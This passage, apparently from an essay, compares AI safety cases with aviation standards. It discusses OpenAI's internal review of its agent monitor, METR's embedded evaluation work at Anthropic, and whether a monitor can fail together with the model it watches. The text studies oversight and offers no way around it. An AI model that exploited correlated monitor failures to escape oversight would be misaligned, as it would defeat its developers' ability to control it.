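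The scale of potential harm makes this hard to reconcile with aviation practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under the F3269 working group's rule, the monitor would need to meet at least level A, which was written for far smaller hazards and which no learned monitor comes close to meeting.

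### Who checks the claims

Most of the checking happens inside the companies. OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job that runs an agent. According to its November account, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review whether the combined protections are enough, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. This resembles self-assessment under UL 4600, but without a published standard to assess against. CIOL notes that OpenAI has released no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often the system has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

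Outside evaluators have begun to get more access to AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would have access like that of employees and would publish its risk assessments. appdated's *Transparenz versus Geschäftsgeheimnisse* reports that six METR staff work inside Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal development systems. Anthropic can ask for justified redactions but cannot veto what they publish. The staff do not see customer data, legally protected material or the architecture of the models. Not knowing the architecture could make it harder for them to judge what a model shares with its monitor, and so how independent the monitor may be.

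Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. This definition covers the independence of people, which UL 4600 also considers, but not the independence of the monitor from the model. An evaluator with no stake in the company could still conclude that the monitor and the model are likely to fail together. Critics quoted by appdated object that developers choose their evaluators and decide how much access each one gets. The Risk Report also contains Claude's review of the assessment. Claude is the least independent reviewer available, though it may still notice errors.

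METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports for the past year. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up one such review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. An aviation safety case with a questionable method would be hard to accept even if the risk were judged low, because in aviation a sound method is most of the evidence. Evaluators of frontier models have other grounds for confidence, including the models' failure so far at some tasks, but those grounds weaken as the models improve.

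Frontier developers may adopt common rules. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. He thinks OpenAI's plan for safety cases, if carried out in full, would put the industry far ahead of where it is, but he is unsure that it would be enough. On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities before developers must demonstrate safeguards. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests setting the benchmarks partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity could show when a model has become strong enough to need a better monitor, but developers would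 have to test the model and monitor together to show that the monitor is good enough.
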